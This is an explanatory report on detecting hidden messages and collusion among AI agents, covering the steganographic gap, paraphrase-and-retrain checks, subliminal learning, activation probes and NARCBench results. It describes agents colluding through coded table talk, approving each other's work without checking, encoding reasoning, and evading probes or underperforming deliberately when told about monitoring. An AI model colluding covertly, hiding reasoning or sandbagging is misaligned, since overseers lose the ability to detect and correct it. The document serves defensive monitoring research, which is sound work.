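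They asked one agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with others. About seven minutes later, it replied that it was an automated research agent checking a fact about a tourist site on Amap. It did not name its model or answer the question about other agents. In a later message, it said it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox but declined to give details of its processes or network for security reasons.

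The exchange shows that outsiders can reach agents they don't control, but the answers are weak evidence about coordination. An agent may not know whether other agents are using its output, and a colluding agent could deny it. Publishing the report also gave every agent that read it the same new information, so later similarity in their behaviour would be harder to interpret.

A stronger test is to give each agent a different random fact and watch where it turns up. Suppose an investigator tells one agent a random six-digit reference number, and another agent that never contacted the investigator later asks about that number. The chance of guessing it is one in a million, so the number almost certainly passed between the agents, directly or through a place that both could read. If the number never reappears, the agents may still be communicating about other things.

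## Testing whether a text tells one model more than another

When a model writes notes to itself, there is no second agent whose bids a monitor could check against a random secret. The monitor can instead give the notes to another model and check whether they help it as much as they help their author. Anwar and colleagues base their measure, the steganographic gap, on this comparison. The measure doesn't need a baseline of innocent text, which is hard to define for reasoning.

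### How the gap works

The test uses an intended reader, which may know a code, and an outsider with similar abilities that doesn't. Both attempt the same task, once with the text and once without it. The text's usefulness to each model is the improvement in its score:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text),

where U is the average score, such as the share of correct answers. The steganographic gap is

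Δ = I_reader − I_outsider.

Suppose the text raises the reader's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the outsider's from 40% to 60%. The gains are 40 and 20 percentage points, so the gap is 20 points. Dividing the gap by the reader's gain gives the normalised gap,

1 − I_outsider / I_reader,

which is 0.5 here. The outsider gets only half as much help from the text as the reader does. A normalised gap of 0 means that the text helps both equally, and 1 means that it doesn't help the outsider at all.

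The number of hidden bits matters much less in this test than in a statistical one. A one-bit message such as "let me win this round" can produce a large gap between the models if the task depends on it, and a long hidden message produces no gap if it is useless for the task. Because the test measures how much a text helps each model, it can in principle work even on perfectly secure steganography.

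### Tracking a coin

In the main experiment, a model was told whether each coin flip matched the one before and had to work out how the last flip landed. Anwar and colleagues trained three versions. The first reasoned in plain words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could write "Sun" or "East" for heads, and "Moon" or "West" for tails.

They then gave each version's notes to the other versions. Every model had to answer without any reasoning of its own, so any improvement had to come from the notes.

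| Codewords in the notes | Outsider | Reader's gain | Outsider's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Knows two of them | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Four | Knows none | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Two | Knows none | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| None | Same version as the reader | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

A gain of 0.52 is 52 percentage points of accuracy. In the first row, the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. (The two approximate gains are calculated from the gaps.)

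The gap was 0.29 in the first row and 0.70 in the third, although the outsider had two unfamiliar codewords to decode in each. An outsider that can already decode "Sun" and "Moon" can probably work out "East" and "West" from the context, while one that can't decode any codewords has nothing to start from. The number of unfamiliar codewords is therefore a poor guide to how much an outsider can decode.

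### Choosing the outsider

A weak outsider can make a code harder to detect. In another experiment, the reader saw ordinary reasoning while the outsider saw a version with some of the words in a simple letter cipher. When both were the same 14-billion-parameter model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no cipher to 1 with every word in cipher. When the outsider was a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher, because the reasoning helped the weaker model more.

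Suppose plain notes raise a strong reader's accuracy from 80% to 95% and a weak outsider's from 30% to 70%. The gap between their gains, reader minus outsider, is 15 − 40 = −25 points. If a code cuts the outsider's gain by 20 points, the gap rises to −5, and a monitor that flags only positive gaps will miss the code.

A weak outsider can also cause a false alarm if the notes are too difficult for it. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several outsiders of different abilities. A gap that remains with a very capable outsider is better evidence of a code than one that appears only with a weak outsider.

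The longer the researchers made outsiders think about the "Sun" and "Moon" notes, the smaller the gap became. The outsiders also stated more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails, so they were decoding the notes and not just guessing better. A measured gap therefore applies only to outsiders given the same amount of time to think.

The gap can also help a monitor produce a readable version of the notes. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the four-codeword notes, rewarding it for a smaller gap and penalising it if the reader's answer changed. The rewritten notes helped the outsider much more and still helped the reader, which nearly eliminated the gap. A similar model trained without the reward for a smaller gap did not achieve this.

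### A cue that anyone can read

A text can contain information that it shouldn't and still have no positive gap. In the loan experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then predicted the decision from its summary alone. The data was biased so that English applicants always failed and Welsh applicants always succeeded. The legitimate rule, that income should exceed expenses, matched the decision only 70% of the time.

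Training rewarded the model for writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. Its accuracy reached about 90%, so the tone of the summaries carried information about the decision.

The outsider was the same model before this training. With the summaries, both models predicted about 88% of the decisions correctly. The reader gained 0.11 from the summaries and the outsider gained about twice as much, which gives a normalised gap of −1. The summaries did not help either model name the applicant's nationality.

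Under this definition, the tone is not steganographic because any capable model can use it. An auditor looking for discrimination would still want to find it, but would need a different test, such as changing only the nationality on an application and comparing the summaries. Anwar and colleagues also note an earlier experiment with the same task, in which much longer training replaced the open cue with a private one that did produce a positive gap. A monitor should therefore repeat the test as training continues.

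The −1 also shows that the normalised gap can mislead when the reader gains little. The difference was only about 11 percentage points, but dividing it by a gain of 0.11 made it look much larger.

### What the test requires

Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using the gap:

- The monitor can intercept the text and replay it to both models.
- It can measure their responses in a controlled setting, without causing irreversible harm.
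- The hidden content affects the reader's behaviour during the test, not at some later date.

A developer testing its own model's reasoning can usually meet the first two conditions, but a procurement platform often can't, because it doesn't run the suppliers' agents and so can't replay a message to them.

The monitor also has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues put reasoning into a cipher that changed letters but left digits alone. When the task was to predict the answers to the problems, the gap stayed near zero because the useful numbers were still readable. When the task was to detect remarks about being in an evaluation, which the researchers had inserted into some texts, the gap rose sharply as they encoded more words. Because the same text can pass one test and fail another, they recommend using a set of tasks based on the harms the monitor is meant to catch.

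Detecting a small gap takes many tasks. If all four accuracies are around 70% and come from separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 2.9 percentage points. Detecting a true gap of 5 points with a 1% false-positive rate and a 95% detection rate would take about 5,300 tasks per set. Using the same tasks for both models should reduce that number, because variation in task difficulty partly cancels out.

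The formula also assumes that each model performs as well as it can. The gap will be too large if the outsider underperforms, perhaps because of a bad prompt, and too small if the reader does. A reader that knows about the test might underperform deliberately, but Anwar and colleagues argue that it would have difficulty doing so convincingly. Ignoring the notes completely would look suspicious, and matching the outsider's performance requires knowing how capable the outsider is. The monitor can make matching harder by using several outsiders and keeping their identities secret.

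### Paraphrasing the reasoning and retraining

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a different check for encoded reasoning. It tests whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has taught the model a code that its earlier version didn't have. The steps are:

1. Collect reasoning that led the trained model to correct answers.
2. Have another language model paraphrase it, keeping the meaning but changing the wording.
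3. Train one copy of the earlier model on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If a code in the wording was important, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. When Anthropic tried this on mathematics problems, the two copies had very similar accuracy, which suggests that encoded reasoning played little part. Anthropic used the check again in its February 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anwar and colleagues called Anthropic the only frontier lab to have published an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the broader claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its listed limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

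The paraphrase has to destroy any code without damaging the reasoning. To test whether this is realistic, Anwar and colleagues trained models to use six known codes in loan summaries, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. The models decoded all the original summaries correctly. The researchers then had another model paraphrase the summaries, once with light instructions adapted from Anthropic's and once with aggressive instructions to disrupt any possible code.

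| Where the code was | Accuracy after light paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase | Gap on the original summaries (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 52 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 48 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 |

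An accuracy of about 50% is no better than guessing. The light paraphrase fully removed only one code, and the aggressive one barely affected the two codes carried by the text's meaning. A faithful paraphrase can't avoid this, because preserving the meaning also preserves any code in it.

The retrained copies may therefore score the same even if the text contains a code, because the paraphrases may still contain it or the earlier model may not have learned to use it from the examples. One can try to allow for an imperfect paraphrase by estimating how much of the code it destroyed. Suppose the copy trained on paraphrases scores 1 point lower, and the paraphrase destroyed at least a fifth of any code. If the score falls in proportion to the amount of code destroyed, the code added at most about 5 points. But the light paraphrase left three of the six codes intact, and in such cases the calculation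 gives no limit.

A difference between the copies is also ambiguous, because paraphrasing can remove useful content. A language model rated 16% of 600 summaries as damaged by the aggressive paraphrase, compared with about 3% for the light one. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. On 2,000 summaries with no code, aggressive paraphrasing reduced a model's accuracy on applications that should fail from 67% to 59%. Someone running the check could easily mistake a loss like that for evidence of encoded reasoning. Paraphrased reasoning may also be harder to learn from for reasons other than lost content.

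These experiments tested only the paraphrasing step. They also used planted codes, and codes that emerge during training may be less regular and easier to disrupt. Mathematical reasoning probably offers fewer ways to put a code in the meaning than a loan summary does. Anthropic's result on mathematics is therefore still some evidence against a code in the wording. That evidence would be stronger if the same paraphrasing had removed known codes planted in the same kind of text.

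The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but its size wasn't always accurate. Financial information alone gives the right decision about 70% of the time, so the expected gap is about 30 points. The 52-point gap for headings was too large because the coded summaries were in an unfamiliar style, which lowered the outsider's accuracy. Having the outsider first rewrite each summary in its own style raised its accuracy from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points. The same step didn't help with the invented risk categories. That code added false information that the reader could ignore but the outsider couldn't, so the larger gap was probably real.

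This comparison gave the gap one advantage, because the researchers knew that the codes revealed the loan decision and used that decision as the task. A monitor that doesn't know what a code is for might choose a task that the code doesn't affect.

### Looking for the capability through transfer learning

The gap and the paraphrase check both start with texts that a model has already written. Shiromani's *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026) instead considers how to find out whether a model can reason steganographically. It looks for this capability through transfer learning, in which training on one task changes how well or how quickly a model learns another.

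Existing skills usually make related ones easier to learn, as when a Spanish speaker learns Italian. A test might therefore train two models to reason in the same new code and count the examples each one needs. If one needs 200 and the other 2,000, the first may already have had part of the skill. But it may also just be a faster learner, so the test should include an equally difficult task unrelated to codes. If the first model needs a tenth as many examples for that task too, its speed on the code isn't evidence of a particular skill at steganography.

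Evidence that a model has the capability wouldn't show that the model uses it, but a developer could then examine that model's reasoning more closely. A later alarm would also be more likely to be real.

### Number lists that pass on a trait

The clearest example of noise-like data that conveys more to one model than to another is subliminal learning, a training effect that Cloud and colleagues described and named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their design. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, which contain no reference to cats. A student model trained on these numbers sometimes acquires the teacher's trait. When asked for its favourite animal, it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

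Cloud and colleagues reported that filters and classifiers found no sign of the trait in the lists, and that the trait passed between models with the same starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

A toy model shows how shared weights could cause this. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its output on number tasks is *a* + *b*, and its preference for cats is *a*. Making the teacher prefer cats raises its *a* to 1, so its output on number tasks also becomes 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy that output. Training adjusts both weights equally until they add up to 1, so *a* ends at 0.5. The student now has a preference for cats, although it was trained only on numbers. The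 same training would not change the preference for cats in a model where that preference depended on a different weight, *c*.

The same is true of larger models if the changes are small. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by *v*. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how each weight affects the outputs on the number task. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first training step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jv*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

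*v* · *J*ᵀ*Jv* = |*Jv*|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore never starts by moving away from the teacher, whatever the task. The experiment was less direct than this, because the teacher had an instruction instead of new weights and the student saw only the numbers the teacher wrote.

The teacher's lists must differ statistically from ordinary ones, even though no one has hidden a message in them and the student doesn't have to decode anything. If the teacher's instruction had no effect on the distribution of its numbers, students trained on its lists would on average turn out the same as students trained on ordinary lists.

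A detector that has the teacher's model might find what a filter misses. It would first have to guess the trait. It could then calculate each number's probability with and without the cat instruction and multiply the ratios of the two probabilities, as in the sequential test described earlier. If each number contributed an average of 0.001 nats, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 6,900 numbers would be enough to raise an alarm at a false-positive limit of 1 in 1,000.

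A more direct test is to train one student on the suspect data and another on comparable innocent data, then ask both about the trait. This is also the best way to find out how much the data affects a particular model. It takes more resources, and the investigator must still ask about the right trait.

The effect may depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA addition might have 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the paper is right, training all the weights should not noticeably pass on the trait. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether LoRA also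 explains the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Traits can also pass through text that anyone can read. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) started with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for its choices. Students trained on its reasoning and answers picked up the same habit, even when the training examples were dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so a filter that removed only rule-breaking answers would have kept them all. The habit also passed to students based on Gemma and Llama, which suggests that it was in the content of the reasoning and didn't depend on shared weights.

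Training on another model's output doesn't always pass on that model's traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on similar neutral ones. The newly trained models were no more censored than the American model they started from. This fits the idea that subliminal learning needs shared starting weights, but the financial material may have contained little sign of censorship. The study comes from CTGT, a company that offers models trained this way and so has an interest in the result.

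After finding that a trait has passed from one model to another, an investigator can train a student from a different model family on the same data. If that student also acquires the trait, the data probably contains something a careful reader could find. If only students with the teacher's starting weights acquire it, reading the data is unlikely to reveal the cause.

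## Reading the models' internal activity

Models that write and read a hidden message must process it internally, even if it leaves no trace in the text. A developer that runs those models can record their internal activity, which gives a monitor evidence that doesn't depend on the wording.

### What a probe is

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), produces 5,120 activations per token at each layer. The activations at the end of an agent's message can reflect everything the agent has read and written so far, including its private instructions.

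A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. Rose and colleagues train one like this:

1. Run groups of agents in which some members collude, and record each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, at five layers near the middle of the model.
2. Rescale each activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training examples.
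3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum separates colluders from honest agents as well as possible.
4. Scale the list of weights, *d*, to a length of 1.

A new agent with rescaled activations *z* then gets the score

*s* = Σ *zᵢdᵢ*.

If there were only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, an agent whose rescaled activations are 2 and 1 would score 2.2, and one whose rescaled activations are 0 and −1 would score −0.6.

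The training set had 36 collusion runs with four agents each, which gave 144 examples, each made up of 5,120 numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's accuracy on training data is therefore no evidence that it works, so probes must be tested on different scenarios. More flexible probes did worse on such tests. On new kinds of task with Qwen3-32B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a small neural network.

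AcMAS, a detector that Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, designed to find hijacked agents, models normal activity instead. It averages the activations of normal agents to get a prototype, μ, and measures how far an agent's activations *h* point away from it:

δ = 1 − cos(*h*, μ).

This is 0 if *h* and μ point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. AcMAS needs labelled attacks only to set its threshold, so it might detect a kind of attack that isn't among them. It may also flag harmless changes in what an agent is doing.

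### Combining scores when nobody knows who is colluding

A monitor has to turn a group's scores into one decision. Suppose the group has ten agents, and honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The monitor allows a 1% false-positive rate for the group.

It could look only at the highest score. Each agent may then have only a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold by luck, which puts the threshold at 3.09. Or it could add up the scores. The sum of ten honest scores has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, so the threshold is 2.33 × 3.16 = 7.36. The detection rates are:

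| Effect of collusion on the scores | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents' scores rise by 3 | 72% | 33% |
| All ten agents' scores rise by 1 | 17% | 80% |

In the first case, each colluder has a 46% chance of passing 3.09, so at least one of them usually does. The sum mixes their scores with noise from eight honest agents. In the second case, individual agents rarely stand out, but the total rises by 10, about three times its standard deviation.

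If it were known which two agents to watch, the monitor could add just their scores and catch them 97% of the time. Otherwise, it can run both rules with a limit of 0.5% each, which catches at least 62% of cases of the first kind and 72% of the second.

Rose and colleagues reach the same conclusion from statistical theory. They know of no test that is most powerful for every group size and signal strength, and doubt that one exists. The highest-score rule follows from assuming that collusion raises one agent's score. If the monitor knows that two of four agents collude, a similar derivation gives a rule they call Deception Split, which subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

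The number of colluders is usually unknown. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use a scan that tries every size. For a suspected group *C* among *n* agents, it calculates

S(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score of the rest) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/(*n* − |*C*|)),

where |*C*| is the number of suspects. The best group of any given size consists of the highest scorers, so the scan has to check only *n* − 1 groups. If four agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.2 and −0.4, the top one gives 1.9, the top two give 2.9 and the top three give 2.0, so the scan names the first two.

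This scan and Deception Split compare agents with each other, so they can't detect a change that raises every agent's score equally. A monitor that uses them should also compare the group's total score with control runs.

For large groups, *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies a rule that converts each agent's score to a p-value and checks, at many cut-offs, whether too many agents fall below the cut-off. Among 1,000 honest agents, about 10 should have a p-value below 1%, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 25 do, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, even if none of the 25 looks alarming alone. The rule uses the largest such excess across all the cut-offs, so the monitor doesn't have to know in advance how many agents collude or how strongly their scores shift.

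### Training on committees and testing on blackjack

Rose and colleagues call their framework for combining scores HELIOS and their benchmark NARCBench. The benchmark has three parts:

- **Core** has 50 committee discussions in 17 fields, such as medicine and auditing. Two of four agents receive an instruction to steer the vote and a private channel to plan in. The probes train on these.
- **Transfer** has 72 runs of six different kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing.
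- **Stego** is the blackjack game mentioned earlier, played 20 times with collusion and 20 times without. One agent counts cards and tells a partner through ordinary table talk when to bet more. The pair invents a new code before each game.

The researchers tested four open-weight models and five rules for combining agents. Besides the highest score and Deception Split, one rule combines the spread and average of the scores, one feeds all the agents' activations to a second classifier, and one measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other. The AUROCs outside the committee setting were:

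| Model | Blackjack, best rule | Blackjack, worst rule | Other tasks, best rule | Other tasks, worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

For each model, the best of the five rules scored 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results. Luck in choosing can't explain scores that high, because with 20 games of each kind, the best of five independent, useless rules would average only about 0.61. The more serious problem is that a monitor has to choose a rule beforehand. For GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity rule was the worst of the five on the committee discussions and the best on blackjack, while for DeepSeek-R1 it was the worst on both.

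The high AUROCs also don't measure how well the rules work at strict thresholds. With Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity rule separated all the blackjack games perfectly, but zero false alarms in 20 honest games is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%. On the other tasks, the best rule caught only 38% of collusion at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. When Mohsin and Rahman pooled those tasks in the released data, the best rule for each model caught 17% to 23%.

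Larger groups made detection harder on the other tasks. With Qwen3-32B and two colluders, going from four agents to eight cut the AUROC of the highest-score rule from 0.84 to 0.51. On blackjack, every rule's AUROC stayed at or near 1.00.

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the blackjack transcripts with different amounts of help:

| What the judge received besides the transcript | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
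|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Examples of committee collusion | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Examples of blackjack collusion | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The judge in the third row is the closest match to the probes because both learned only from committees. But the judge saw only the public table talk, while the probes read activations from agents whose context included their secret instructions. Some of the probes' advantage may come from those instructions rather than from the hidden signals.

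### Detecting the instruction instead of the message

In NARCBench, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and keeping the instruction out of the final prompt that all the agents share. But the activations at that point still depend on everything earlier in the agent's context. The researchers also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. Neither half had an instruction, though, so this control can't show whether the main probe relies on one.

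Mohsin and Rahman tested this in 2,500 committee episodes with Qwen3-14B. In some episodes, agents received the colluders' instruction plus a note saying that they had decided to refuse, and then refused. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' recipe could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS had the same weakness, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction.

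Including refusers in the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00. The researchers then deleted the instruction and the private messages from the model's context and ran the same messages through it, and the AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of the fall could be due to the model processing its messages in an unfamiliar context. On a second task and with two other models, the AUROC after the deletion was between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction doesn't account for all of the signal.

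This probe raised an alarm in 90% of episodes in which the colluders acted on the instruction, but also in 59% of episodes in which they received it and did not act on it.

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents identical prompts that let them choose whether to collude, then training a probe to separate those that colluded from those that refused. Even without the instruction in the context, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. Its best version detected 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. More training examples didn't help.

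The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, so it can respond to more than an instruction in the prompt. But at its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of innocent runs. The probe for decisions flagged no innocent runs, but it caught only 14% of the collusive ones. The test covered just ten scenarios, and the probes may have picked up some other trace of the training.

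None of these experiments shows that a probe can detect a payload. A better control for the blackjack game would give the agents the same instructions and the same code, but give the card counter random counts, so that its messages contained no information about the cards. If the probe raised as many alarms as before, it would be detecting the agents' roles or their use of a code, not whether useful information had passed between them.

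A developer who can read the full prompt can look for the instruction there. A detector of instructions can still be useful when the monitor can't see them, for example if an attacker has slipped one into a document that an agent reads.

A second leak inflates results on the committee task. A monitor that scores an episode after the vote can check whether anyone voted for the colluders' option. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule using only this check had an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion. The same rule detected nothing before the vote. They recommend scoring every attempt, including those that fail, before the outcome is known.

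### Collusion without an instruction

Rose and colleagues also tried their probes in an environment where two agents check each other's work. A bug limits the length of the agents' messages, so neither can send enough for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway.

With the probes from the committee task, the rule that gives all the activations to a second classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73, and the similarity rule reached 0.64. The other three rules scored between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. One of these was the highest-score rule, which had reached 1.00 on blackjack with the same model.

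The earlier figure of 2 episodes in 229 with explicit coordination comes from Claude Sonnet 5, which read only the agents' justifications of their verdicts and their reflections on them. Mohsin and Rahman tested other recorded episodes of emergent collusion, from the group that designed this environment. A simple classifier that counts words had an AUROC of 0.89 on those episodes, because the agents colluded openly in their messages, while the researchers' probe had 0.50. Agents that collude without being instructed to may therefore leave more evidence in their messages than in the activations these probes measure, so transcripts are still worth reading when a probe is available.

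A second experiment, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, produced too little collusion for a useful test. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution for others to use.

### Agents that know about the monitor

Agents that know about a probe may produce different activations, whether or not they try to hide anything. Das and colleagues (2026) observed the drop in detection at a fixed threshold mentioned earlier when they told colluders that a probe was monitoring them.

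This can happen if the warning lowers everyone's scores. Suppose honest agents average 0 and colluders average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and catches 95% of colluders. If every score falls by 1, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold now catches only 75% of them, and false positives drop to 0.04%.

Mohsin and Rahman saw this pattern in their own test. The detection rate fell from 87% to 71% when all the agents received a warning, and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade the monitor. False alarms almost disappeared. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, so developers should calibrate it on control runs in which the agents know as much about the monitoring as they will in deployment. These agents were only following a prompt, and a model trained against the probe might learn to evade it more thoroughly.

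### Smaller models and other companies' models

The signal was weaker in smaller models. Averaged over all five rules, the AUROC on blackjack was 1.00 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B. On the other tasks it was 0.87 and 0.64, although GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion in only three of the six kinds of task. Rose and colleagues suggest that more capable models coordinate better and stick to the collusive task more consistently, which would make the signal clearer. But the four models also differ in design and training, so size may not explain the difference.

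Each model also needs its own probe or baseline, because activations from different models have different meanings and often different lengths (2,880 numbers per layer in GPT-OSS-120B and 5,120 in Qwen3-32B).

Access is a bigger obstacle. The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* explains that developers can read the activations of their own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read that model's. A company that runs all its own agents can therefore probe the whole group, but nobody can do so on a procurement platform where each supplier rents a different closed model.

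The AI companies that run those models could apply the probes themselves and send the platform only a p-value for each agent and round. The platform could then combine the p-values without seeing anyone's activations or prompts. The companies would first have to calibrate their probes on the same kind of innocent auctions, and the platform would have to trust them to report bad results about their own customers.

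## Checking an alarm before believing it

When hidden messages are rare, most alarms are false, so each one needs checking. Radio astronomers have had a lot of practice at this because, as Anderson and colleagues note, no search for alien transmissions has yet produced a repeatable detection.

### How SETI treats a candidate

Astronomers first check a signal by pointing the telescope at the star, then away, then back again. A signal from the star should disappear when the telescope points elsewhere. Interference from a nearby phone or satellite usually remains, because it leaks in from the side. Astronomers then look for human sources that could explain the signal, and observe the star again on another day.

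Astronomers searching for alien signals can check only a few candidates, so most of their work goes into choosing them. SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to analyse 14 years of data from the Arecibo telescope. *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network to search more than 480 hours of recordings.

| Stage | SETI@home | Ma and colleagues |
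|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | About 12 billion detections | 2,917,789 signals |
| Left after filtering or grouping | About 20 million groups | 20,515 signals |
| Chosen by people | About 200 of the 1,000 they examined | 8 signals, from five stars |
| Observed again | 80 so far, of a planned 92 | All five stars |

Many of SETI@home's top-ranked groups turned out to be interference or noise. In one, the same frequency had appeared four other times while the telescope was pointing somewhere else. The team could observe only 92 candidates with a larger telescope in China, because they had 23 hours on it and each candidate took 15 minutes. They divided the 92 observations among different types of signal so that the most common type didn't use them all.

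Anderson and colleagues point out that a search can find only the signals that make its short list, so it still misses a faint signal that the software registers but nobody examines. The same is true of a monitor for AI agents. If its detector flags 95% of hidden messages, but only 30% of those rank high enough for a person to look at them, the system catches about 29% of all hidden messages.

Ma and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.9993 on simulated signals, yet it flagged about 2.5% of the pieces of real data it examined. The team observed the five stars again in May 2022 and found nothing like the eight signals. They drew no conclusion about where the signals came from. A signal that doesn't return may have been interference or may have come from a transmitter that was switched off.

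### The signal from Proxima Centauri

The best example of a full investigation is the one into blc1 ("Breakthrough Listen candidate 1"). In April 2019, the Parkes telescope in Australia picked up a very narrow radio signal near 982 MHz while observing Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun. The signal lasted about five hours, and its frequency drifted smoothly, as it would if the transmitter were on a moving planet. It disappeared whenever the telescope pointed away from the star.

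Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, first checked that the equipment had worked properly and that no registered Australian transmitter used that frequency. They then asked whether the telescope would have noticed the signal when it was pointing away. Those observations lasted 5 minutes instead of 30, and were aimed at objects that emit radio noise of their own. Together these differences would make the same signal about three times weaker relative to the noise:

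√(30/5) × 48/38 ≈ 3.1.

The signal had averaged 18 times the noise and should still have been visible at about 6 times the noise, so its absence was real evidence. The team also compared the drift with the motion of cars, aircraft, satellites, space probes and a passing asteroid, and none matched. They found nothing when they observed the star again in November 2020, and for 12 hours a day around the second anniversary of the detection.

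The explanation came from signals that the software had rejected because they also appeared when the telescope pointed away from its target. The team found 111 of these that appeared at the same time as blc1 and drifted in proportion to it. Of these, 36 had the same shape as blc1. Another 27 signals were mirror images that drifted in the opposite direction. Three of the lookalikes were separated from blc1 by multiples of about 2 MHz, a common frequency for the clocks in electronic devices.

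Two radio signals can mix inside electronics and create new ones at other frequencies. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that blc1 was one of these by-products, and that its strength happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's movements. They never identified the device responsible.

That coincidence is less surprising given how many similar signals there were. If each of the 64 had only a 1% chance of fading at the right moments (an invented figure), there would still be a 47% chance that at least one did. The software picked out the one that did because it was designed to find signals that disappear when the telescope turns away.

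### A procedure for AI output

An investigator who finds an unexplained string or a suspicious pattern of words can follow much the same routine, with the advantage that a developer can rerun the agents.

The first step is to save the records and write down the exact claim to be tested, for example that agent B bids low whenever agent A's note contains the word "harbour". Otherwise, the investigator can keep adjusting the claim until it fits the records.

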